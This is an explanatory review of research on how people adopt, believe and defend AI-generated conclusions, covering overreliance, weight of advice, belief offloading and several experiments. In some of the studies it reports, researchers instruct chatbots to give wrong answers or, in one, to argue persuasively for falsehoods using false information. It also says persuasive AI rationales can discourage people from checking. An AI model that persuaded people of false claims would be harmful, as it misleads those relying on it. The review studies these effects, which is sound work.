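# How AI-generated conclusions affect the beliefs and persuasiveness of the people who rely on them

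## How an AI's answer can become a person's belief

People now get advice on health, money, law, politics and scientific research from chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn to write fluent answers from huge amounts of text. Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers study how often people follow this advice, whether they end up believing it, and how well they can argue for it afterwards. An AI-generated conclusion is an answer, judgement or claim that an AI system has produced and a person may adopt. If the person did part of the reasoning or writing, it is an AI-assisted conclusion.

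Suppose a woman who sleeps badly asks a chatbot whether a supplement would help. The chatbot recommends magnesium and gives a few reasons, and she buys a packet. A month later, a friend complains of the same problem. She tells him to try magnesium, and he asks how she knows.

Getting from the chatbot's answer to the conversation with her friend involves four steps. She first saw the answer, then adopted it, meaning that she gave the AI's conclusion as her own, whether or not she believed it. At some point she may have come to believe it, so that she would now affirm it without the chatbot. Finally, to defend it to her friend, she needs reasons that she can produce herself and that hold up when he questions them.

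An AI's answer can affect a person's actions, beliefs or persuasiveness without affecting the others. Someone might buy the magnesium tablets an AI recommends because they are cheap and seem harmless, while having very little belief that they work. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, cites several earlier findings that people accept advice despite reservations about the system that gave it. Or she might firmly believe in magnesium but be able to tell a friend only that she read about it somewhere. People can also defend claims they do not believe, as debaters do. An experimenter who records which answers people submit has therefore measured adoption, and needs another measurement to draw conclusions about belief.

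### Reliance, and when it is a mistake

Most experiments on AI advice study what researchers usually call reliance, which *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes as the extent to which users adopt AI output in their own judgement. Reliance is a behaviour and can differ from trust, which is an attitude of willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people's estimates of a decision aid's reliability did not match their use of it. It also describes one with a conversational bot, in which the trust people reported differed substantially from the trust they showed. People also have motives other than trust for relying on a machine, such as saving time or finding out what it can do.

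*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to the system when that is undesirable. One of its examples is a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly cited six cases that a language model had made up. Underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so the person must be able to tell which it is.

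Researchers measure how people rely on an AI by asking them for an answer, showing them the AI's answer, and letting them revise their own. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the cases where only the person or only the AI was right at first into four outcomes. If the person was right, keeping their answer is correct self-reliance and changing it is overreliance. If the AI was right, changing their answer is correct AI reliance and keeping it is incorrect self-reliance.

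In a hypothetical example of this scoring, a person answers 100 questions alone and gets 70 right, the AI gets 90 right, and their errors are independent.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right at first | 63 | 7 |
| Person wrong at first | 27 | 3 |

If she follows the AI every time, she scores 90. Doing so corrects 27 of her mistakes but replaces 7 of her right answers with wrong ones. On the four-outcome scheme, she relied on the AI in all 27 cases where she should have, and on herself in none of the 7 where she should have. Under the broader definition that Ibrahim and colleagues use, she overrelied 10 times, because she also accepted the AI's wrong answers on 3 questions she had already got wrong. If she always chose the right answer when either she or the AI had it, she would score 97.

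But suppose she cannot tell the AI's 10 errors from its 90 correct answers. If she rejects some of its advice at random, she gets, on average, one fewer answer right for every five she takes back, so her best policy is to follow the AI throughout. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) still does not call this behaviour "appropriate", because she is merely complying with the system. That is a reasonable way to define the term, but it is not a good reason to criticise her. Shaw and Nave (2026) worry about uncritical acceptance more than most, yet they grant in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that deferring to a statistically superior system can be adaptive or even optimal.

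Influence alone therefore does not show that someone was mistaken to follow an AI. To show that, a researcher needs cases where the AI was wrong and, ideally, evidence that the person could have noticed. Quizzes easily provide such cases because their correct answers are known, but life choices and ethical judgements mostly do not. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that overreliance in these areas is harder to detect and may matter more. Language models complicate this further because a single reply can be partly right.

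### The weight of advice

Where the answer is a number, researchers can measure influence by degree. In the standard set-up, the judge–advisor system, a person makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

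Say someone guesses a jar holds 100 coins, an adviser says 140, and she settles on 130. She moved 30 of the 40 coins between her guess and the adviser's, so the weight she gave the advice is 30/40 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved their estimates 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested expertise. Bailey and colleagues treat 50 per cent as the rational benchmark, because the average of two independent estimates usually beats either one, and by that standard people give advice too little weight. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*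 lists two explanations for this: people anchor on their first number, and they know their own reasons but cannot see the adviser's. A chatbot gives reasons with its answer, so the second explanation applies less to chatbots, and these averages may not hold for them. The main literature search for the meta-analysis also dates from February 2020, before today's chatbots existed.

The benchmark of one half also assumes that the adviser is about as accurate as the person. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight on the adviser's estimate is V₁ / (V₁ + V₂), where V₁ is the variance of the person's errors and V₂ is the variance of the adviser's. Equal accuracy gives 0.5. In the coin example, 0.75 is the best weight if the variance of her errors is three times the adviser's. A high weight, like a high rate of adoption, is not evidence of a mistake unless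 someone has checked how accurate the adviser is.

Averaging this measure hides how people respond on individual trials. Love and colleagues point out that a person who ignores the advice on 70 per cent of trials and copies it on the other 30 per cent has a mean weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. The formula divides by zero when the advice matches the first estimate, so researchers drop those trials (2.33 per cent of answers in *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how patients with schizophrenia take advice). The measure therefore misses any confidence that people may have gained from the agreement. When people move past the advice, researchers commonly cap the value at 1, as *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* does.

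The formula misses more about the later steps from advice to belief. It doesn't measure whether the woman who moved to 130 will go back to 100 the next day. Her score would be 0.75 whether she moved because the adviser sounded expert, because she recounted the coins, or because she wanted to finish the task. The score also doesn't show whether she understands why 130 is a better answer or could explain it to a friend. And the formula needs a first estimate, which a person who opens a chatbot before thinking about the question does not have.

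### Aversion and appreciation before chatbots

Earlier research asked whether people prefer advice from humans or from algorithms, and the results were mixed. In a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, people who watched a forecasting algorithm make a mistake lost more trust in it than people who saw a human make the same mistake, an effect now known as algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found that people often preferred an algorithm's judgement to a human's in structured tasks, which they called algorithm appreciation. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* that professional forecasters showed less of this appreciation than laypeople, and that their accuracy suffered for it. These findings predate systems that hold a conversation and argue for their answers, but they do rule out any general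 law that people reject machine advice or defer to it.

### Offloading, surrender and offloaded beliefs

Three newer terms describe how much of the thinking a person hands over. The oldest and mildest, cognitive offloading, means using an external aid, such as a shopping list or an appointment alarm, to reduce mental effort. *Designing Against Deskilling* notes that this is not harmful in itself. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of generative AI and mathematics practice, gives the example of a student who uses a calculator for the arithmetic but keeps track of the problem's structure.

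Cognitive surrender is Shaw and Nave's term for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own reasoning. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person who is already reasoning consults the AI and works the result into that reasoning. In surrender, the person has a brief first reaction, turns to the AI, and adopts its answer without checking it. The woman with the sleep trouble would have been offloading if she had asked the chatbot to list the evidence on several supplements and then compared them. If she read "magnesium" and went to the shop, that was surrender. The distinction is hard to observe from outside because she buys the same supplement either way. In their experiments, Shaw and Nave infer surrender when people follow wrong AI answers, but this cannot separate a person who never checked from one who checked and missed the error.

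Surrender concerns one answer at one moment. Belief offloading, letting an AI system do the work of forming a belief that one then holds as one's own, extends over time. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, set three conditions for it:

- Dependence. The person's commitment to the claim arises from the AI's output, so that its framing, synthesis or recommendation is a non-trivial cause of the belief. Using the AI to look up something one already believes does not count.
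- Commitment or action. The person endorses the claim, reasons from it, or does things that presuppose it.
- Sustained conformity. The person's later reasoning and actions stay in line with the AI's original output after the conversation has ended.

The magnesium case plausibly meets all the conditions. The idea came from the chatbot, she spent money on it, and a month later she was recommending it. She may have felt throughout that she was making up her own mind, but the first condition concerns only what caused the belief.

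Guingrich and colleagues are inconsistent about whether a case must meet all three conditions. Their formal definition uses "if and only if", but they then write that earlier stages may already qualify and that the third condition marks the point where the belief stabilises. In a footnote, they describe the whole phenomenon as graded. If all three conditions are required, no experiment that ends with the session can demonstrate belief offloading, though a great many could under the looser reading. The strict reading seems more useful, since Guingrich and colleagues themselves rely on persistence to separate belief offloading from one-off deference.

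The paper's main example is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain. The newcomer keeps shopping there and gradually comes to identify with a "posh" crowd, although their own values would have led them to ALDI, a discounter. If the chatbot had set out distance, price and quality and left the choice to the newcomer, that would have been cognitive offloading. The example is a little awkward because it shows a habit and an identity more clearly than any particular belief. The paper draws a neater contrast with delegation, where a person tells the AI to research a policy but judges the policy herself. She has offloaded the belief if she endorses the policy mainly because the AI endorsed it.

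People have always believed things on the word of others, but Guingrich and colleagues argue that relying on AI is different. They say human testimony passes on a belief that someone else already holds, whereas an AI generates or frames a claim that the user would not have produced independently. This contrast is weaker than they need, because a doctor who makes a diagnosis also produces a claim that the patient could not have reached. Their argument about scale is stronger. Millions of people consult a handful of models, and beliefs depend on one another, so a person who accepts a chatbot's answer about which news sources are reliable will go on to form many further beliefs from those sources. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, and they leave the size of such effects as an open empirical question.

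### Feeling that a conclusion is one's own

The woman might answer her friend's question with "the chatbot told me" or "I looked into it". Her choice may depend partly on psychological ownership, the feeling that an idea or piece of work is "mine", regardless of who legally or actually authored it. Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Interventions*, take three sources of this feeling from earlier theory: perceived control over the thing, intimate knowledge of it, and investment of oneself in it. She would have little of any of these if she asked one question and quickly bought the tablets. After an hour of follow-up questions and a month of taking the tablets and noting how she slept, she would have some of all three, even though the chatbot made the original suggestion.

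Feeling ownership of an idea is different from believing it, since a person can be sure of a fact without feeling that it is hers. It is also different from claiming credit. Ahmed and colleagues note that people may present AI-generated text as their own work without feeling that it is theirs. Experiments on writing with AI suggest that people's sense of ownership grows with how much they contribute.

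## When people accept AI answers, including wrong ones

An experimenter must control when an AI is wrong to test whether people adopt its wrong answers as readily as its right ones. Shaw and Nave did this in three experiments with 1,372 people, and they base their case for cognitive surrender on the results.

### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

The participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, shown beside each question. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

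Study 1 had 359 people work on puzzles in a laboratory. Those without a chatbot got 45.8 per cent right. Those with one got 71.0 per cent right when the chatbot's answer was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They opened the chat for just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. Those working alone got 54.2 per cent of the puzzles wrong. The 14.3-point fall in accuracy, from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent, is a better measure, but it is averaged over all the questions, including those for which people never opened the chat. If the chatbot made a difference only where people opened it (52.8 per cent of the questions on which it was wrong), its errors lowered accuracy on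 those questions by about 27 points, which is still a large effect.

People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, rating their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, against 65.3 for those without it. Some of the extra confidence was justified, since they got about 51 per cent of the puzzles right overall. But if the ratings are read as percentages, people with the chatbot overestimated themselves by about 26 points and people working alone by about 20, so calibration was slightly worse with the chatbot. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

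### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In Study 2, Shaw and Nave gave about half of their 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The deadline did not reliably increase reliance on the chatbot, although they had expected it to. People with the deadline followed 72.3 per cent of the wrong answers they saw, and people without it followed 74.6 per cent. The deadline mainly made people worse at the puzzles. On the one question that everyone had to answer without the chatbot, accuracy was 46.9 per cent without the deadline and 32.6 per cent with it.

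Correct answers from the chatbot made up for this. Under the deadline, people who opened the chat at least twice got 71.3 per cent right when the chatbot was right, far better than people did alone with unlimited time. When it was wrong, they got 12.1 per cent right. People who rejected a wrong answer under the deadline were about twice as likely to end up with another wrong answer as with the right one.

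Study 3 tested whether 450 people online would take more care if they had a reason to. About half of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group. It also followed slightly more of the right answers (92.2 against 87.6 per cent), so it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones and not just more suspicious.

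Even so, the paid group followed more than half of the wrong answers it saw. Its members answered 64.2 per cent of questions correctly without the chatbot, but only 45.5 per cent when they had a chatbot that was wrong. Shaw and Nave also asked people in this study how confident they were after each answer. People were more confident with the chatbot than without it (82.2 against 77.5), and equally confident whether it was right or wrong. Still, the answers they felt surer of were more often correct.

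### When a fallible chatbot still helps

Study 1 contains enough information to work out how reliable a chatbot must be before access to it helps. Suppose it is right on a share p of such puzzles. At the accuracy rates in Study 1, people with access get on average

71.0p + 31.5(1 − p)

per cent of the puzzles right. This is better than the 45.8 per cent that people manage alone if

p > (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 14.3 / 39.5 ≈ 0.36.

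Access to the AI therefore helps on average if the AI is right on more than about 36 per cent of the puzzles. In the experiment it was right on about half, so access raised the average participant's score by about 5 points.

The calculation assumes that people would consult and follow the chatbot just as often if its reliability changed, which is doubtful. Someone who trusted it enough to copy every answer would score p, so she would need it to be right 45.8 per cent of the time to break even. The threshold also depends on the questions. These puzzles have a tempting wrong answer, so people do badly on them alone, and the chatbot's errors are often ones they would have made themselves. People who do better alone need a more accurate chatbot to break even. For the paid group in Study 3, the same formula gives a threshold of (64.2 − 45.5) / (81.0 − 45.5), or about 53 per cent.

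Participants in Study 1 gained on average from using the chatbot, although the word "surrender" suggests a loss. They could have gained more by catching the chatbot's errors, and Study 3 suggests that some people can catch more of them than they usually do. "Surrender" fairly describes how some people arrive at an answer, but whether they were wrong to do it depends on the AI's reliability, which Shaw and Nave set themselves.

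### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

A person who is unsure can also decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people.

Marcoccia and colleagues looked for questions that an AI would get wrong, so that they could distinguish deference from the sensible use of good advice. They chose six about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, because little text online mentions such details for a language model to learn from. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always gave wrong answers. (Some stronger models often got all but the hardest question right.) If people with access to this AI answered more questions, the reason could not be that it had given them correct information.

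In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, compared with 6 per cent for people who could ask it. The live system had failed on about a tenth of requests, so Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time the gap was larger, at 44 per cent without the AI and 3 per cent with it.

Saying "I don't know" had no advantage over guessing in these two experiments. In the next three, some participants therefore earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither earned nor lost anything by saying "I don't know." In Study 3 they got a reminder of this rule with every question. In Study 4 the AI's answer appeared without participants asking for it.

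| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

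The fall in correct answers is more worrying than the fall in "I don't know". Without money at stake, people got about a third as many questions right with the AI as without it. The AI must have displaced answers that they knew or could have guessed, because using it only where they had no idea would not have reduced the number they got right. They were also far more confident. In Study 2, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it when no money was at stake.

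Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline to answer more often, but less so when they had the AI. Money made a small difference to how often people declined, and the difference was about the same with and without the AI in all three experiments. Under the payment rule, answering pays only if a person is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. Based on the rates in Study 3, people lost an average of about half a cent per question without the AI and about 6 cents with it.

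Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that their participants were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. The tool was unreliable, but the participants did not know that. Someone whose chatbot has usually been right could reasonably trust its answer about a film. The experiments show that people keep deferring to AI when it harms them, but not that they had good reason to stop. Marcoccia and colleagues also leave open whether people would stop saying "I don't know" as much if the AI were usually correct, which would be less of a concern.

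### Learning from a bad track record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested in four experiments whether people who keep using a bad assistant learn to ignore it. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

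The adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the participant, and Jones and colleagues recorded how often the participant switched to its answer.

| | Adviser right on all 4 earlier questions | Right on 2 | Right on none |
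|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: feedback, participant unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: no feedback, participant unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: feedback, participant sure and correct | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: no feedback, participant sure and correct | 38% | – | 48% |
| Experiment 4: feedback, participant sure | 90% | 55% | – |

Participants did learn when they got feedback, meaning that they saw the correct answer after each conversation. In Experiment 3, an adviser that had always been wrong talked only 21 per cent of them out of a correct answer they were sure of. Without feedback, they learned nothing that affected their choices. An adviser that had been wrong all four times was about as persuasive as one that had always been right, and the difference between 38 and 48 per cent in the table could easily be chance. Experiment 3 is stronger evidence than the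 first two because it randomly assigned people to feedback or no feedback, whereas Experiments 1 and 2 ran at different times.

Even feedback had a limited effect when people were unsure of their own answers. In Experiment 1, participants had just seen the adviser fail four times, and 61 per cent still switched to its answer even though they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were, which leaves about 21 percentage points that chance doesn't explain.

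The early conversations of Experiment 3 concerned questions that participants had answered confidently. In those conversations, the adviser persuaded participants without feedback 81 per cent of the time when it argued for the truth and 48 per cent when it argued for a falsehood. They resisted many of the false claims but did not come to distrust the adviser. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

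People's own knowledge also gives them only weak protection against wrong answers. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that true claims had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over false ones when people were 90 per cent confident in their first answer, but only about 1 point when they were 50 per cent confident. People usually ask a chatbot about things they are unsure of. Even the answers that participants gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong 45 per cent of the time.

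People showed little sign of needing time to trust the assistant. In Experiment 4, participants accepted its answer in 83 per cent of their first disagreements with it, before it had any track record. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and falls only when people see evidence of failure. Their advisers lied on instruction, though, and an ordinary chatbot's mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. All the conversations also took place in a single session, so the experiments don't show how months of use would affect trust.

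### Advice from other people

Experiment 4 also compared the AI with human advisers. Jones and colleagues paired online participants and asked one of each pair to persuade the other, with positions assigned in the same way as for the AI. Nobody told participants whether their adviser was a person. Across all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83 per cent of the time and with the human advisers 65 per cent of the time. When they disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, they came to agree with the AI 83 per cent of the time and with the humans 50 per cent.

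A good track record also helped the AI more than it helped human advisers. On the final question, the AI persuaded 90 per cent of people if it had always been right and 55 per cent if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Being right may not have helped the human advisers because they often could not explain why they were right. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with about 5 per cent for the AI. Some invented facts, for example that Mount Everest is less than a mile high. These results compare an AI with strangers who knew little about the question, so they do not show that people prefer a chatbot's advice to a doctor's.

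The human advisers had all answered the questions before they were paired, so Jones and colleagues could check whether people argue better for their own first answer. Overall, they did not. On the final question, they succeeded 50 per cent of the time when arguing for that answer and 48 per cent when arguing against it.

Advisers were more persuasive when the claim they defended was true, especially if they had to argue against their own first answer. In that case they succeeded 74 per cent of the time when their first answer had been wrong and the new position was true, but 26 per cent when their first answer had been right and the new position was false. When they argued for their own answer, they succeeded 56 per cent of the time if it was true and 43 per cent if it was false. People may find it hard to argue for something they think is untrue, but that does not explain why they did so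 well with truths they had first rejected. Their first answers were mostly tentative, with an average confidence of about 65 per cent across the 30 questions, and a firm conviction might help an advocate more.

### Who resists wrong answers

In Shaw and Nave's first two studies, people who reported more trust in AI on a questionnaire used the chatbot more and followed more of its wrong answers. Results for two other traits were less consistent. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test rejected more wrong answers in Study 1 but not in Study 2. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, used the chatbot less in Study 1, but when they did use it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its errors. When Shaw and Nave pooled all three studies, both traits were associated with greater resistance to wrong answers. Some of this may reflect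 competence, because people who can solve the puzzle themselves can see that the chatbot is wrong even if they aren't suspicious of it.

Jones and colleagues also found that people with a higher need for cognition were harder to persuade. But participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade in those subjects, even though they answered more of the questions correctly at first. Most of them claimed only modest expertise, so this finding may not apply to professionals.

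### What overreliance looks like on screen

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people, mostly students, as they worked with a GPT-4 chatbot, because questionnaires and final answers don't show what people do during the work. The participants ranked items by usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers instructed the chatbot to give a wrong ranking, 11 errors about the article and 20 errors about Copenhagen, and to defend them if challenged. For the summary and the trip plan, the researchers measured overreliance by the share of these errors that remained in the participant's work. For the ranking, they compared each person's score with and without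 the chatbot.

They then used a clustering program to group short stretches of activity, of 10 to 60 seconds, and looked for groups that went with high or low overreliance. Five differences stood out:

- Copying. When planning the trip, people who overrelied copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left the text as it was. Others pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result.
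- Reading the task first. People who overrelied little often began the summary or the trip plan by scrolling through the task page without touching the chatbot. Liu and colleagues never found this pattern in the high-overreliance groups.
- Going back to the chatbot. In the ranking task, people who overrelied returned to the chatbot's reply for each item, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. Others read the reply once and then did the ranking themselves.
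- Editing. People who overrelied on the chatbot for the summary scrolled to prominent parts of the page and pasted long passages. Others went to particular places in the text and made small changes.
- Hesitating. Some people who overrelied in the ranking task paused for a long time, typed and deleted a question to the chatbot, and then accepted its answer anyway. Only nine people showed this pattern.

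The last pattern shows how someone can have doubts and still be misled. One participant described asking the chatbot for a ranking, discussing the controversial items with it, and then submitting the list. The chatbot would have kept generating arguments for its errors however long the discussion went on, though the discussion may have felt like checking. Participants also had a search engine on the same screen, which they could have used to find many of the mistakes about Copenhagen. Another participant, who showed little overreliance, asked about conditions on the moon and how each item could be useful there, and then used that information to rank the items.

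These patterns are correlations, and most of them appeared in only one of the three tasks. Some are nearly true by definition, since a person who pastes whole paragraphs containing planted errors without editing them will submit those errors. Reading the task before opening the chatbot is more informative because it happens before any error appears. Some participants who overrelied little said they already had an outline or a rough idea of what they wanted to write, which fits this pattern. But people who read first may be more careful in general, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether making others read first would help.

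### Whether low stakes exaggerate deference

Almost all of these participants were students or paid online volunteers, and being wrong had little or no consequence for them. They may have copied the AI to finish sooner, and they might take more care over a medical decision or a contract. If so, the experiments overstate how much people defer to AI when a mistake would have serious consequences.

In Shaw and Nave's research, people in the laboratory rejected 20.2 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, and unpaid people online rejected 20.0 per cent. The online setting therefore does not explain their results. Having money at stake helped somewhat in Marcoccia and colleagues' Study 3. People with money at stake asked for the AI's answer an average of 4.53 times in six questions and got 16 per cent of the questions right, while the others asked 5.27 times and got 11 per cent right. But people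 without the AI got 27 per cent right, so most of the loss in accuracy remained.

The larger improvement in Shaw and Nave's Study 3 may owe more to feedback than to pay. Marcoccia and colleagues offered money without telling people after each question whether they had been right, and accuracy rose only a little. Jones and colleagues gave feedback without paying for accuracy, and the share of people persuaded by an adviser that was always wrong fell from 48 to 21 per cent. The tasks differ too much for this comparison to be conclusive, but an experiment that varied pay and feedback separately could settle the question. If feedback does matter more, high stakes alone will not protect people from wrong answers, because many important decisions give slow or unclear feedback. For example, a woman who takes magnesium for a month and sleeps better cannot easily tell whether the tablets helped.

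A better reason to think that these experiments exaggerate is that two sets of them ruled out checking with another source. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, and Jones and colleagues excluded people who admitted to using it. Outside an experiment, someone with a worrying symptom can look it up elsewhere or call a doctor, and she is more likely to do so the more she has to lose. Higher stakes might therefore protect people mainly by making them check with another source. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether their participants looked anything up.

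Other features of the experiments have the opposite effect. Jones and colleagues warned participants that the adviser might sometimes be wrong, told them to think critically, and mentioned deception in the consent form. Few chatbot users get such a clear warning before each session. The largest reward for a single answer in any of these experiments was 20 cents and a lottery entry, so they show that people still defer when they have small incentives to be right. None of them tested people who could lose a job, a patient or a large amount of money by being wrong.

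## How AI explanations and arguments change what people believe

Chatbots usually give reasons with their answers. The chatbot that recommended magnesium might have told the woman that several trials had found it helps people fall asleep. She could check the recommendation by looking up the trials. Or she could find the reason sensible and feel that she had checked, although she still would not know whether the trials exist.

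Either response makes her more likely to accept a right answer, but only checking makes her less likely to accept a wrong one. Researchers can therefore tell the two apart by comparing how often people accept right and wrong answers, with and without an explanation. In a task with two possible answers, an explanation changes people's accuracy by

p × (rise in acceptance of right answers) − (1 − p) × (rise in acceptance of wrong answers)

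where p is the share of the AI's answers that are right. Suppose the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, and an explanation makes people accept all its answers 5 percentage points more often. Their accuracy rises by 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 points, even though they have not become any better at spotting errors. A small gain in accuracy is therefore not evidence that an explanation helped people check.

### Explanations that raise reliance but not accuracy

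In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to make 20 predictions, each from a table of facts about a person. Some predicted whether a student would pass a class, and others whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. Participants learned the right answer after each decision.

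People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction. More persuasive wording did not increase reliance further, and the extreme version seems to have put some people off. Neither accuracy nor the match between confidence and accuracy changed measurably.

GPT-4o was right about 67 to 76 per cent of the time, so following it more often should have raised accuracy slightly. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, which would have cancelled some of the gain. Only 80 people saw each type of explanation, too few to rule out a gain in accuracy of one or two percentage points, so the increase in reliance is the firmer finding. GPT-4o had no information about the person beyond the table participants saw, so its explanations could not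 give them new facts.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 proposals. The proposals were real entries to a social-impact competition run through MIT Solve. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Press reports describe all the evaluators as experienced, but a summary by D3, a Harvard research institute, lists 72 experts and 156 non-experts.

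Evaluators with AI were 19 per cent more likely to agree with its recommendations than those working alone, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding a written rationale increased compliance but did not improve decisions beyond what the recommendation alone achieved. The study's 2025 abstract reports that both AI groups, with and without the rationale, made better decisions than people working alone. A later version, quoted in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), reports better decisions only for the group without the rationale.

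The harm came mostly from rejections. According to Wright, evaluators who saw a rationale more often followed the AI's recommendations to reject, so they turned down more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The later version says that the rationales discouraged people from overruling the AI when it was wrong, by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". These errors are judged against the panel's opinion, which can also be wrong about unconventional ideas, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded.

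*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the consultancy Okoone's summary of the study, reports agreement with the AI of roughly 75 per cent in both AI groups and 54 per cent among people working alone. If those figures are right, the recommendation alone produced most of the agreement, and the rationale mainly changed which recommendations people followed.

An eye-tracking experiment gives some direct evidence that people can read an AI's explanation instead of checking its advice. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people judged an AI's advice about a shift plan. When the advice came with an explanation, they looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. However, they did not accept more of the advice and were no more confident in their decisions. People may look less at the evidence without becoming more likely to accept the advice,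 at least when the explanation is not very persuasive.

### When people can check the reasons

An explanation is more useful when it is easy to check. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments in which Cohen, Kraus and colleagues compared several kinds of AI support. People caught 16.2 per cent of the AI's mistakes when they saw a fluent explanation, and 37.5 per cent when they instead saw the AI's estimate of how likely it was to be right. The first version of their paper called this a "Persuasion Paradox", in which explanations raise confidence and reliance without making the human-AI team more accurate.

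In August 2026 Cohen and colleagues revised the paper and dropped the word "persuasion". They now report that differences in how well people caught errors with the four kinds of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055), and conclude that no single kind works best everywhere. They had already found in the first version that the result depended on the task. Explanations did little for accuracy on visual puzzles but gave the best results on logic problems written in words. A plausible reason is that readers can check a verbal argument line by line, but have to work through a picture again to check a description of it.

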